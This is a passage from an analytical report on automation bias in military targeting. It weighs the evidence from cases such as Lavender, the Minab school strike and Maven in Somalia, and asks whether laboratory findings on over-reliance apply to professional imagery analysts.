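What the click did also matters. If accepting a suggestion only put an object on a list for someone else to examine, a careless click might waste a few minutes of that person's time. But the second person may check less carefully, assuming the first analyst has already looked. An inquiry could establish whether this happened by comparing how long each of them had the original image open.

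### Lavender

The best-known claim about hasty review comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

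The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny. That report makes it less likely that a few disaffected officers invented the complaint, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second figure.

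The army's rule and the officers' account could both be accurate, because a rule that requires independent examination doesn't guarantee that anyone has time for it. Records of when each officer opened a file, what they looked at and when they approved the target would settle much of the dispute, but neither side has published any.

Abraham's sources also described a check of the software's accuracy, which field reports rarely include. They said staff examined a random sample of several hundred marked people and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of the errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marked people are wrongly marked, and ten of those 100 are women. Removing the ten women leaves 90 wrongly marked men among 990 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 9 percent.

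If the officers' account is right, though, automation bias may not be the best explanation for what they did. They said the army had approved wide use of Lavender's lists after the accuracy check, without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. Commanders would then have known roughly how often the software was wrong and chosen to accept that error rate. Training officers to distrust the software would do little to change such a policy.

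### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR broadcast carried by WBOI, cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, but NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

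*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who study satellite images and build target lists years ahead of a war. The school stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was probably already on such a list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an Iranian business listing mentioned the school. Many people suspected AI because the military was using Maven with Anthropic's Claude model built in, but in this account AI mostly helped the military find unknown or moving targets.

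Much of that account describes normal practice rather than what happened in Minab. For example, the sources said that human reviewers would have looked over the target in the last day or two before the strike, and would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed anything odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports the main finding of a later Los Angeles Times investigation, that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry that called it a naval facility. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. It is unclear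 whether anyone used the optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts describe a human error that other people failed to correct. An analyst spotted the change, but the information got lost between two databases. None of the accounts describes a detector marking the school as a military building and a reviewer accepting the mark.

By October, however, Bloomberg had reported that Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that finding. Officials said the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on and that it had no update. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school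 strike* had relayed a CNN report of an earlier delay. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike on Minab* (2026) also describes the internal inquiry, but it adds little independent support because Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster.

"Over-reliance on AI" could mean several things here. Maven might have suggested the building based on the old database entry, and reviewers might have accepted the suggestion. That would be a commission error, even though a human had put the mistake into the database. Staff might instead have assumed that the software would warn them if a site had changed, and taken the lack of a warning to mean that it hadn't, which would be an omission error. Commanders might also have planned more strikes than their staff could check because they expected the software to do the rest of the checking. Bloomberg's summary fits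 all of these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Even if Maven did propose the school, investigators would still have to ask whether people working without it would have struck the same building. They might well have, because the wrong entry was in the official database and several human reviews had already failed to correct it. The best argument that AI contributed is that it sped up the process, and a reviewer with more time might have opened a current image and seen the playground walls or the entrance.

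The press figures don't establish a link either. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but added that this number need not be because of AI. The matching figures don't show that the software suggested every target the military struck.

A provision in the House's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of finishing it. To show automation bias, the report would need to establish whether Maven displayed the school as a target, what evidence reviewers could have opened alongside it, and whether they opened any.

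### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

Another possible sign of trouble is a rise in civilian deaths after a tool arrives. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), produced in partnership with The Intercept, examined this for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from airstrikes. According to Manson, Maven's computer vision reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept version, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

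| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this difference is not statistically significant with so few strikes and could be chance.

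The military had also changed its rules for strikes before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The Mail & Guardian attributes the rise in strikes to Trump's directive, citing Amnesty International's counts of at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The 2017 count was already an increase, though Maven did not reach Somalia until near the end of that year.

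Looser rules could raise civilian deaths even if no analyst trusted a machine too much. Suppose Maven correctly finds a truck carrying fighters, with a family walking nearby. The commander would hold fire under the old rules but attack under the new ones, even though the detection is correct in both cases. Maven could also have increased deaths just by finding more genuine targets, since more strikes mean more chances of hitting someone else. The tool would then have caused harm, possibly serious harm, but not because people believed wrong outputs.

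*Maven's dawn* reports no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, contrary to its supporters' claims. This is a fair reply to them, but the same figures can't show that AI increased harm either. The headline of The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) implies a firmer connection than the article does. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

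The counts of deaths are disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. They were a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018. The Pentagon investigated that strike and found that its forces had followed standard procedures, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). If investigators check only whether people followed procedure, they may never find out whether someone gave a detection too much weight, because accepting a detection can be part of the procedure.

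Manson also reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. These figures do not show that poor detection caused the Somali deaths, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the terrain there was not unfamiliar in the same way. "Accuracy" could also mean either the share of real objects that the models found or the share of their marks that were correct. If most marks were wrong, operators may have ignored them. When the Israeli radar analysts worked with an aid that was right a third of the time, they became more cautious about reporting targets.

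### The strike near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home at the time. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

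The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

As far as anyone has reported, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which made up for a human omission. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat, and nothing in the published story suggests that Maven had identified them. The commander may have read more into the detection than it contained, which would be automation bias. Or he may have decided that any vehicle close to the raid was too dangerous to ignore, and would have attacked just as quickly if a drone pilot had pointed it out. Radio recordings from that night might show which explanation is right, because they would contain what he was told about the vehicle and what he asked.

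A later account also links the detection to Barakat more firmly than the original reporting does. Shabibi writes that Maven detected "a vehicle" as Barakat's was heading south through the village, which strongly implies that it was his. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, describes the detected vehicle as the one carrying him. Its only source is the Intercept article, and it labels its evidence as press reporting only. The register, the Intercept and Airwars all report the same investigation, so they do not count as three separate confirmations.

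### Strikes that the military says involved AI

After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first time the military publicly connected AI to individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An earlier military report had judged it more likely than not that two civilians died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

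In this case, a named official confirmed that AI was used and an official review confirmed the harm, so both facts are better supported than anything in the Syrian case. But there is no public account of what the software marked. It may have wrongly identified a building or correctly identified a weapons store near al-Rawi's home. An analyst could have accepted its suggestion at a glance or spent an hour confirming it.

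The table compares the sourcing of these cases, along with the false report about a Chinese ship that a chatbot helped to produce.

| Case | Who confirms AI's role | Who confirms the harm or mistake | Was the machine's output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Unnamed officers; the army disputes how it used the system | Unnamed officers | About 10% of marks, by their account |
| Minab school | Press accounts of an unreleased inquiry | Preliminary Pentagon finding, as NPR confirmed | Unknown |
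| Somalia, from 2017 | Manson's book, but not for individual strikes | Airwars; the military admits far less | Unknown |
| Barisha, 2019 | Manson's book | The survivor; the military rejects his claim | Apparently not |
| Iraq, 2024 | A named military official | A Pentagon review | Unknown |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unnamed sources | Unnamed sources | Yes, by their account |

The table omits the soldier clicking "accept" because nobody has reported any harm or mistake in his case. Of the six cases it includes, only the one about the ship involves a specific wrong output that a specific analyst reportedly passed on, and neither the military nor any document has confirmed it. The Iraqi strikes have the best official confirmation, but there is the least information about how anyone used the machine. Agencies could fill in much of the last column, since they hold the images, the marks and in many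 cases the later intelligence that showed what was there.

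## Whether laboratory findings apply to professional analysts

No agency has published error rates for its own analysts, so estimates have to start from experiments, mostly on students, online workers and radiologists. An analytic unit differs from a typical experiment in at least eight ways, which don't all affect error rates in the same direction. The table gives each difference's likely effect on how often analysts make an error when they have the opportunity.

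| Difference in an analytic unit | Commission errors | Omission errors | Under-use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional participants | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed evidence |
| More skill at the task | Fewer | Fewer | More | Some evidence for each |
| Rarer targets | Fewer per wrong cue | More | More | Evidence for omissions, mostly reasoning for the rest |
| Higher stakes | Fewer, if people answer for accuracy | Unclear | More, if false reports bring more blame | Mixed evidence |
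| Little feedback | More | More | More | Mostly reasoning |
| Months with a reliable tool | More | More | Less | Some laboratory evidence |
| Team review | Depends on who can stop a report | Depends on who can stop a report | Depends on who can stop a report | Reasoning, with some evidence on misses |
| Deliberate deception | More | More | More | Reasoning |

### Professional status and skill

Professional analysts aren't necessarily good at the particular task being studied. Kamali and colleagues tested how well intelligence analysts could tell photographs from AI-generated images. Before their course, the analysts did no better than non-experts in earlier work, who scored about 75 percent on the larger collection from which the images came. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63 percent and those with some experience scored about 74 percent, though each group had only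 about ten people.

Skill at the task is a better reason to expect fewer errors. In the Sandia experiments, a classifier that missed cooling towers hurt novices' performance but not nuclear experts', and people who identified practice aircraft well were less likely to change their answers on a machine's advice. But skill can also lead people to use an aid too little, as with the airport screeners who never turned theirs on.

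Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for a similar pattern in studies of AI systems that explain their advice. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. They report that the evidence was much weaker when domain experts did tasks from their own work. They suggest that people with no stake in a task put little effort into reviewing the advice.

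Their counts are inconsistent. The list of nine studies includes one study twice, so it contains only eight. They then sort the studies that found automation bias into groups of five, two and three, which total ten because two of the grouped studies are not in the list. Their introduction also cites one of the listed studies as having found little or no automation bias.

If each study is counted once, ten of the 14 found automation bias and four did not. The contrast between experts and other people rests on the seven studies in which experts did realistic tasks. Three of these found weak evidence of automation bias and four found none. Judging by their titles, five of the seven concern medicine and none concerns intelligence or overhead imagery. Three of the seven titles refer to clinicians' perceptions, acceptance or needs, and studies of those topics may not measure how often people accept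 wrong advice.

A study that finds no automation bias may also have found that people under-used the AI. Ziadeh and Knoche cite one of the four studies, which was about clinicians, as evidence that people avoid AI systems that complicate their work. They also say that tiring visual work may lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted, which is a reason to be less optimistic about image analysts. One of the two studies they cite for this was about ophthalmologists.

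### When online workers overrode an AI

People with little at stake don't always follow automated suggestions. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) tested 132 online workers, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. Each person saw 192 images with suggestions from a neural network and 64 without. The network was less accurate than people for one group, about as accurate for another and more accurate for the third. All three groups did better with suggestions than without, and the researchers concluded that participants showed no automation bias.

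They defined automation bias very strictly, as always choosing the network's answer. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, and a person working alone would get 80 right, including 24 of the 30 that the network gets wrong. When shown the network's suggestions, the person follows its wrong answer on 12 of those 24 images and gets 68 of the 70 that it classifies correctly. The person's accuracy is still 80 percent, well above the network's, even though they lost 12 correct answers by following it.

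The study's other comparison, with the best possible score, is more convincing. That score counts an image as correct if either the person or the network would have classified it correctly. In the invented example, it would be 94. The real participants came close to their maximum, so they probably didn't give up many correct answers, although the paper doesn't report how often they followed wrong suggestions.

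Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations. People are expert at recognizing everyday objects and have a good sense of when they are unsure. Participants also had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think carefully. Finally, they saw the correct answer after every image, so they could learn when to rely on the network. The experiment did not vary any of these factors, so it can't show which mattered.

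An imagery analyst looking at a familiar vehicle in a clear photograph has the first advantage. A unit could provide the second by requiring confidence ratings, but it can rarely provide the third.

The result also weakens Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, as did those in five of the studies that found automation bias. A lack of personal stake therefore doesn't always produce automation bias, although a short test had first screened out people who were clicking at random.

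### The claim to the first military evidence

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes its West Point results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". But Setter and colleagues had tested 12 serving Israeli analysts 18 years earlier and found that they marked more distractors with the most precise aid. Setter and colleagues do not use the term "automation bias", but they warn that an analyst who trusts an ATR too much may miss its errors. The 2001 experiment on 16 military personnel had also measured how cues draw attention away from other targets.

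The West Point experiment counted how often people gave up their own answer for wrong advice, whereas the 2007 paper reports only overall hit and false alarm rates. However, the 2007 participants were expert analysts working with a familiar kind of imagery. The West Point participants were cadets who spent a median of 12 minutes on an online survey and made 20 commission errors in total.

*An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) reports a further study in which radar analysts worked on images with ATR marks. According to the University of Haifa's summary, the study aimed to compare two magnifying tools and test a window of reference pictures. Measuring reliance on the marks was not among its listed aims, so even the best line of research on real imagery analysts leaves open whether the laboratory findings apply to them.

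### Rare targets, stakes and feedback

Targets are far more common in most laboratory searches than in real ones. Standard search experiments have a target on half or even all of the trials, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50 percent to 10 and then 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 percent to 16 and then 30 percent. It also describes an experiment in which a wrong mark from computer-aided detection did more harm when targets were rare.

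Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals at work also miss targets more often when they are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Each case was read by only one radiologist. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12 percent.

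Part of the difference came from greater caution in the clinic, where the false alarm rate was 20 percent, compared with 27 percent in the laboratory. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.37 compared with 1.79. If the radiologists had only become more cautious, they would have missed about 17 percent of the cancers instead of 30. They may also have ended their searches sooner in the clinic, or the two settings may have differed in some other way. The split between caution and other causes is rough, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

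The images carried CAD marks, but Evans and colleagues did not compare readings with and without them, so the additional misses weren't necessarily omission errors. The result is still a good reason to expect analysts in wide-area searches to miss more than laboratory participants do. Greater caution should also make them reject more correct boxes and accept a smaller share of wrong ones, though they would see many more wrong boxes for every correct one.

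The same experiment suggests that high stakes don't prevent misses. Evans and colleagues expected radiologists to be more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but the radiologists missed more cancers there. The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes reduce commission errors. Accountability for accuracy helped students but had no significant effect on airline pilots.

Analysts also get much less feedback at work than participants get in the laboratory, so both commission and omission errors should persist. Under-use could persist too, because an analyst who lost trust in a good detector after one memorable mistake may never learn of its later successes. These predictions rest mostly on reasoning, although the students in Bahner's study did become more watchful after a miss they knew about.

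### Familiarity, colleagues and opponents

The 12 Israeli analysts each saw 36 images with boxes, and an analyst in a busy unit might see that many in a morning. Months of mostly correct boxes should make people check less, which would increase commission and omission errors and reduce under-use. The finding that people make more errors with consistently accurate automation supports this, but it comes from comparing experimental conditions. If the detector is poor, analysts could instead learn to ignore it over time.

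Most experiments also test people alone, but a colleague may review an analyst's report. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs missed fewer rare cancers than individuals. Pairs who searched in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while those who searched separately became more willing to report a cancer.

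The effect of a second reader on each type of error depends on who can stop a report. Suppose each of two readers accepts 20 percent of wrong boxes and 80 percent of correct ones, and their judgments are independent. If both have to agree, they pass 4 percent of the wrong boxes but only 64 percent of the correct ones. If either can file the report alone, they pass 36 percent of the wrong boxes and 96 percent of the correct ones. The first rule reduces commission errors but increases under-use, and the second does the reverse. Omission errors follow the same pattern as under-use when both readers search the image, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report can't catch them.

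Expecting a second check may also make the first reader less thorough. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, people covered less of an image in their first search when they knew CAD marks would follow than when they had no CAD. An analyst who knows a colleague will check the image next could also search less thoroughly.

An opponent's decoys and camouflage should increase both commission and omission errors, and analysts who know about the decoys may also reject correct cues. In the closest experiments, researchers chose tempting errors themselves, such as the arrow that pointed people wearing a headset to a look-alike object. An opponent could also adapt to what analysts had learned, which those researchers didn't do with their participants.

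### How many wrong cues a study needs

None of these comparisons gives a rate for working analysts. To measure one, researchers would show analysts wrong cues and count how many they accept. The number of independent judgments needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected acceptance rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. To estimate a rate of 5 percent to within 2 points, n is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456. Only about 23 of those judgments would be acceptances.

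Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people follow a machine much more than others do. If k analysts each judge m wrong cues, their judgments carry about as much information as

km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between judgments by the same analyst.

Kamali and colleagues' results suggest a rough value for r. They reported a standard error of 0.03 for one group's accuracy before training. If that group made a quarter of the 2,544 judgments, or 636, the standard error would have been about 0.018 had those judgments been independent. The 636 judgments therefore carried about as much information as 220 independent ones, which implies an r of about 0.05. The next table shows what a study would need at that value to match 456 independent judgments.

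| Analysts | Wrong cues per analyst | Total judgments of wrong cues |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No number is enough | None |
| 24 | 361 | 8,664 |
| 32 | 48 | 1,536 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 |

If r is 0.05, 12 analysts can never supply the equivalent of more than 240 independent judgments, because extra cues only add information about the same 12 people. The true r for accepting wrong cues may be higher. The students in the first cockpit experiment, for example, ranged from following none of the wrong directives to following all of them. If r were 0.1, even 32 analysts would be too few. Researchers would also need many different wrong cues, since one good decoy might fool everyone.

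A large agency could still manage this. If 5 percent of the cues were wrong, as with a detector that is right 95 percent of the time, each of the 32 analysts would judge 960 cues, which would take 16 hours at one cue a minute.

### Planting errors in live work

Analysts might be unusually careful during those 16 hours because they would know they were being tested. Planting errors in live work avoids this problem. None of the radiologists in the 2013 study reported recognizing a planted case, so their 30 percent miss rate probably reflects how they normally read cases.

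To make the planted cases look real, Evans and colleagues invented names, dates of birth and identification numbers and attached suitable medical histories. They kept the cases out of the official records and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. The researchers added only 100 cases over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 percent, a change they thought too small to affect the results. At that pace, planting 1,536 cases would take more than 11 years.

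An intelligence agency would face further obstacles. Several units may be watching the same ground, and one of them could contradict or repeat a false report about it, whereas no other doctor sees an invented patient. Whoever approved the test would have to accept some risk that a report of a fake launcher would reach a commander. They would also have to accept that analysts would spend time on the fake launcher instead of on real targets. Analysts might also refuse to consent if the results could affect their careers.

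Omission errors should be easier to test this way, because an analyst who misses a planted target leaves no false report to withdraw. But testers couldn't safely remove a correct box from a current image, because the analyst might then miss a real launcher. They would have to use older images of sites where the answer no longer mattered.

### How much carries over

The strongest argument for applying laboratory findings to professional analysts is that automated aids affect very different people in similar ways. Marks on an image made radar analysts, airport screeners and some radiologists more willing to report a target, but usually did little to improve their ability to recognize one. Some psychologists also assume that experts and novices share basic mechanisms of visual search. If they do, training may change what analysts recognize without changing how a box on the image draws their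 attention or when they stop looking.

The strongest argument against applying laboratory findings to professional analysts is that laboratory participants usually have less to check against. They see one image for a few seconds or minutes, along with an automated assessment of it. An analyst may be able to open last month's image, call a colleague or wait for the next satellite pass, and any of these could expose a wrong cue. Error rates also depend heavily on how an experiment is designed. Students in a cockpit simulator followed about 65 percent of wrong directives, while cadets switched to wrong advice about 8 percent of the time.

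Professional analysts probably make commission errors for the same reason laboratory participants do, but the laboratory rates do not carry over. When an aid gives a wrong cue, analysts are likely to accept some targets they would have rejected unaided, especially in images that are hard to read. The 2007 results support this directly, although the analysts had some reason to report targets more readily, since the aid was right four times in five. No published study rules out an acceptance rate for wrong cues of either 5 percent or 25 percent.

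The evidence that laboratory findings apply to professionals is stronger for omission errors. When radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), they appear to have missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than when they worked without it. Both lay people and professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they are in wide-area search, so laboratory miss rates are more likely to be too low than too high for that task. The nuclear experts' results suggest that laboratory rates may be too high for targets that analysts know well.

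Laboratory findings are least useful for predicting under-use, because most experiments put the cues on the screen whether or not participants want them. When lay participants in the rare-cancer experiments could choose whether to see the CAD marks, they chose to see them on only 34 percent of trials. A working analyst may likewise be able to leave a tool closed for weeks. The Israeli analysts found fewer targets with the least precise aid than without it, so professionals can respond badly to a poor detector. How often they reject a good one probably depends so much on the tool and its history in the unit that each unit would have to measure its own rejection rate.
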